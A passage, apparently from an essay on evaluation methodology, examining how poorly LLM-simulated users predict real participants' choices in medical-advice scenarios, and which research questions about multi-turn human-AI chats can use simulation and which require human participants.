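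A simulation that is too optimistic could still be useful if it showed which scenarios cause trouble, but this one hardly did. For level of care, when simulated participants scored ten points higher on one scenario than another, real participants scored only about three points higher with GPT-4o, three with Llama 3 and two with Command R+. For naming conditions, simulated and real scores were unrelated with all of the models. These estimates are imprecise because each uses only ten scenarios. The slopes for level of care would be somewhat shallow anyway, since simulated scores mostly jumped between 0 and 100% while human scores varied less, but that wouldn't explain slopes of about zero for the conditions.

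The jumps are a serious problem in themselves. In 26 of the 30 combinations of scenario and assistant, all ten simulated participants got the level of care right or all ten got it wrong. If ten participants nearly always do the same thing, they count as little more than one under the formula for the effective number. The 300 conversations would carry about as much information on this question as 30, and running each scenario another hundred times would add almost nothing. Bean and colleagues used one fairly simple set of instructions for the patient, so a better simulated user, perhaps one trained on real messages, might behave more variably and give better predictions.

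### Which questions need people

Poor prediction of human decisions is less of a problem for the experiments with split instructions, because the simulated user only has to deliver known information plausibly and the outcome measured is the assistant's answer.

Researchers could use the same approach to estimate the correlation between replies in the same chat, which the analysis of evidence needs. They could run many requests several times, grade every reply and calculate how strongly successes and failures cluster within a chat. The simulated user should be able to correct mistakes, though. If it never does, errors will stay in the history and the replies will seem more dependent than they are in chats with people like Marta. Even a good estimate would not show how many pieces of evidence the user thought she had.

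Simulation can show the effects of a given way of delegating work. A researcher could have a simulated user check every reply, every third reply or none, and count the errors that remain in the finished document. But the researcher has to assume how often real people check. *Evaluating Multi-turn Human-AI Conversations* describes a travel-planning experiment in which the simulated user graded every step from 1 to 5 and left when its patience ran out. Such an experiment can show which assistants would lose an impatient user, but the researcher must also assume when real travellers would lose patience.

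In a simulation, researchers can, for example, add a caveat at random after exactly the same history, as many times as they like, so they can easily meet the conditions for identifying a message effect. They need no human participants to measure whether the assistant's next answer is correct. But if they measure whether the user adopts a wrong figure, the result is about the model that plays the user, and they would have to show the same replies to people to learn whether people react the same way.
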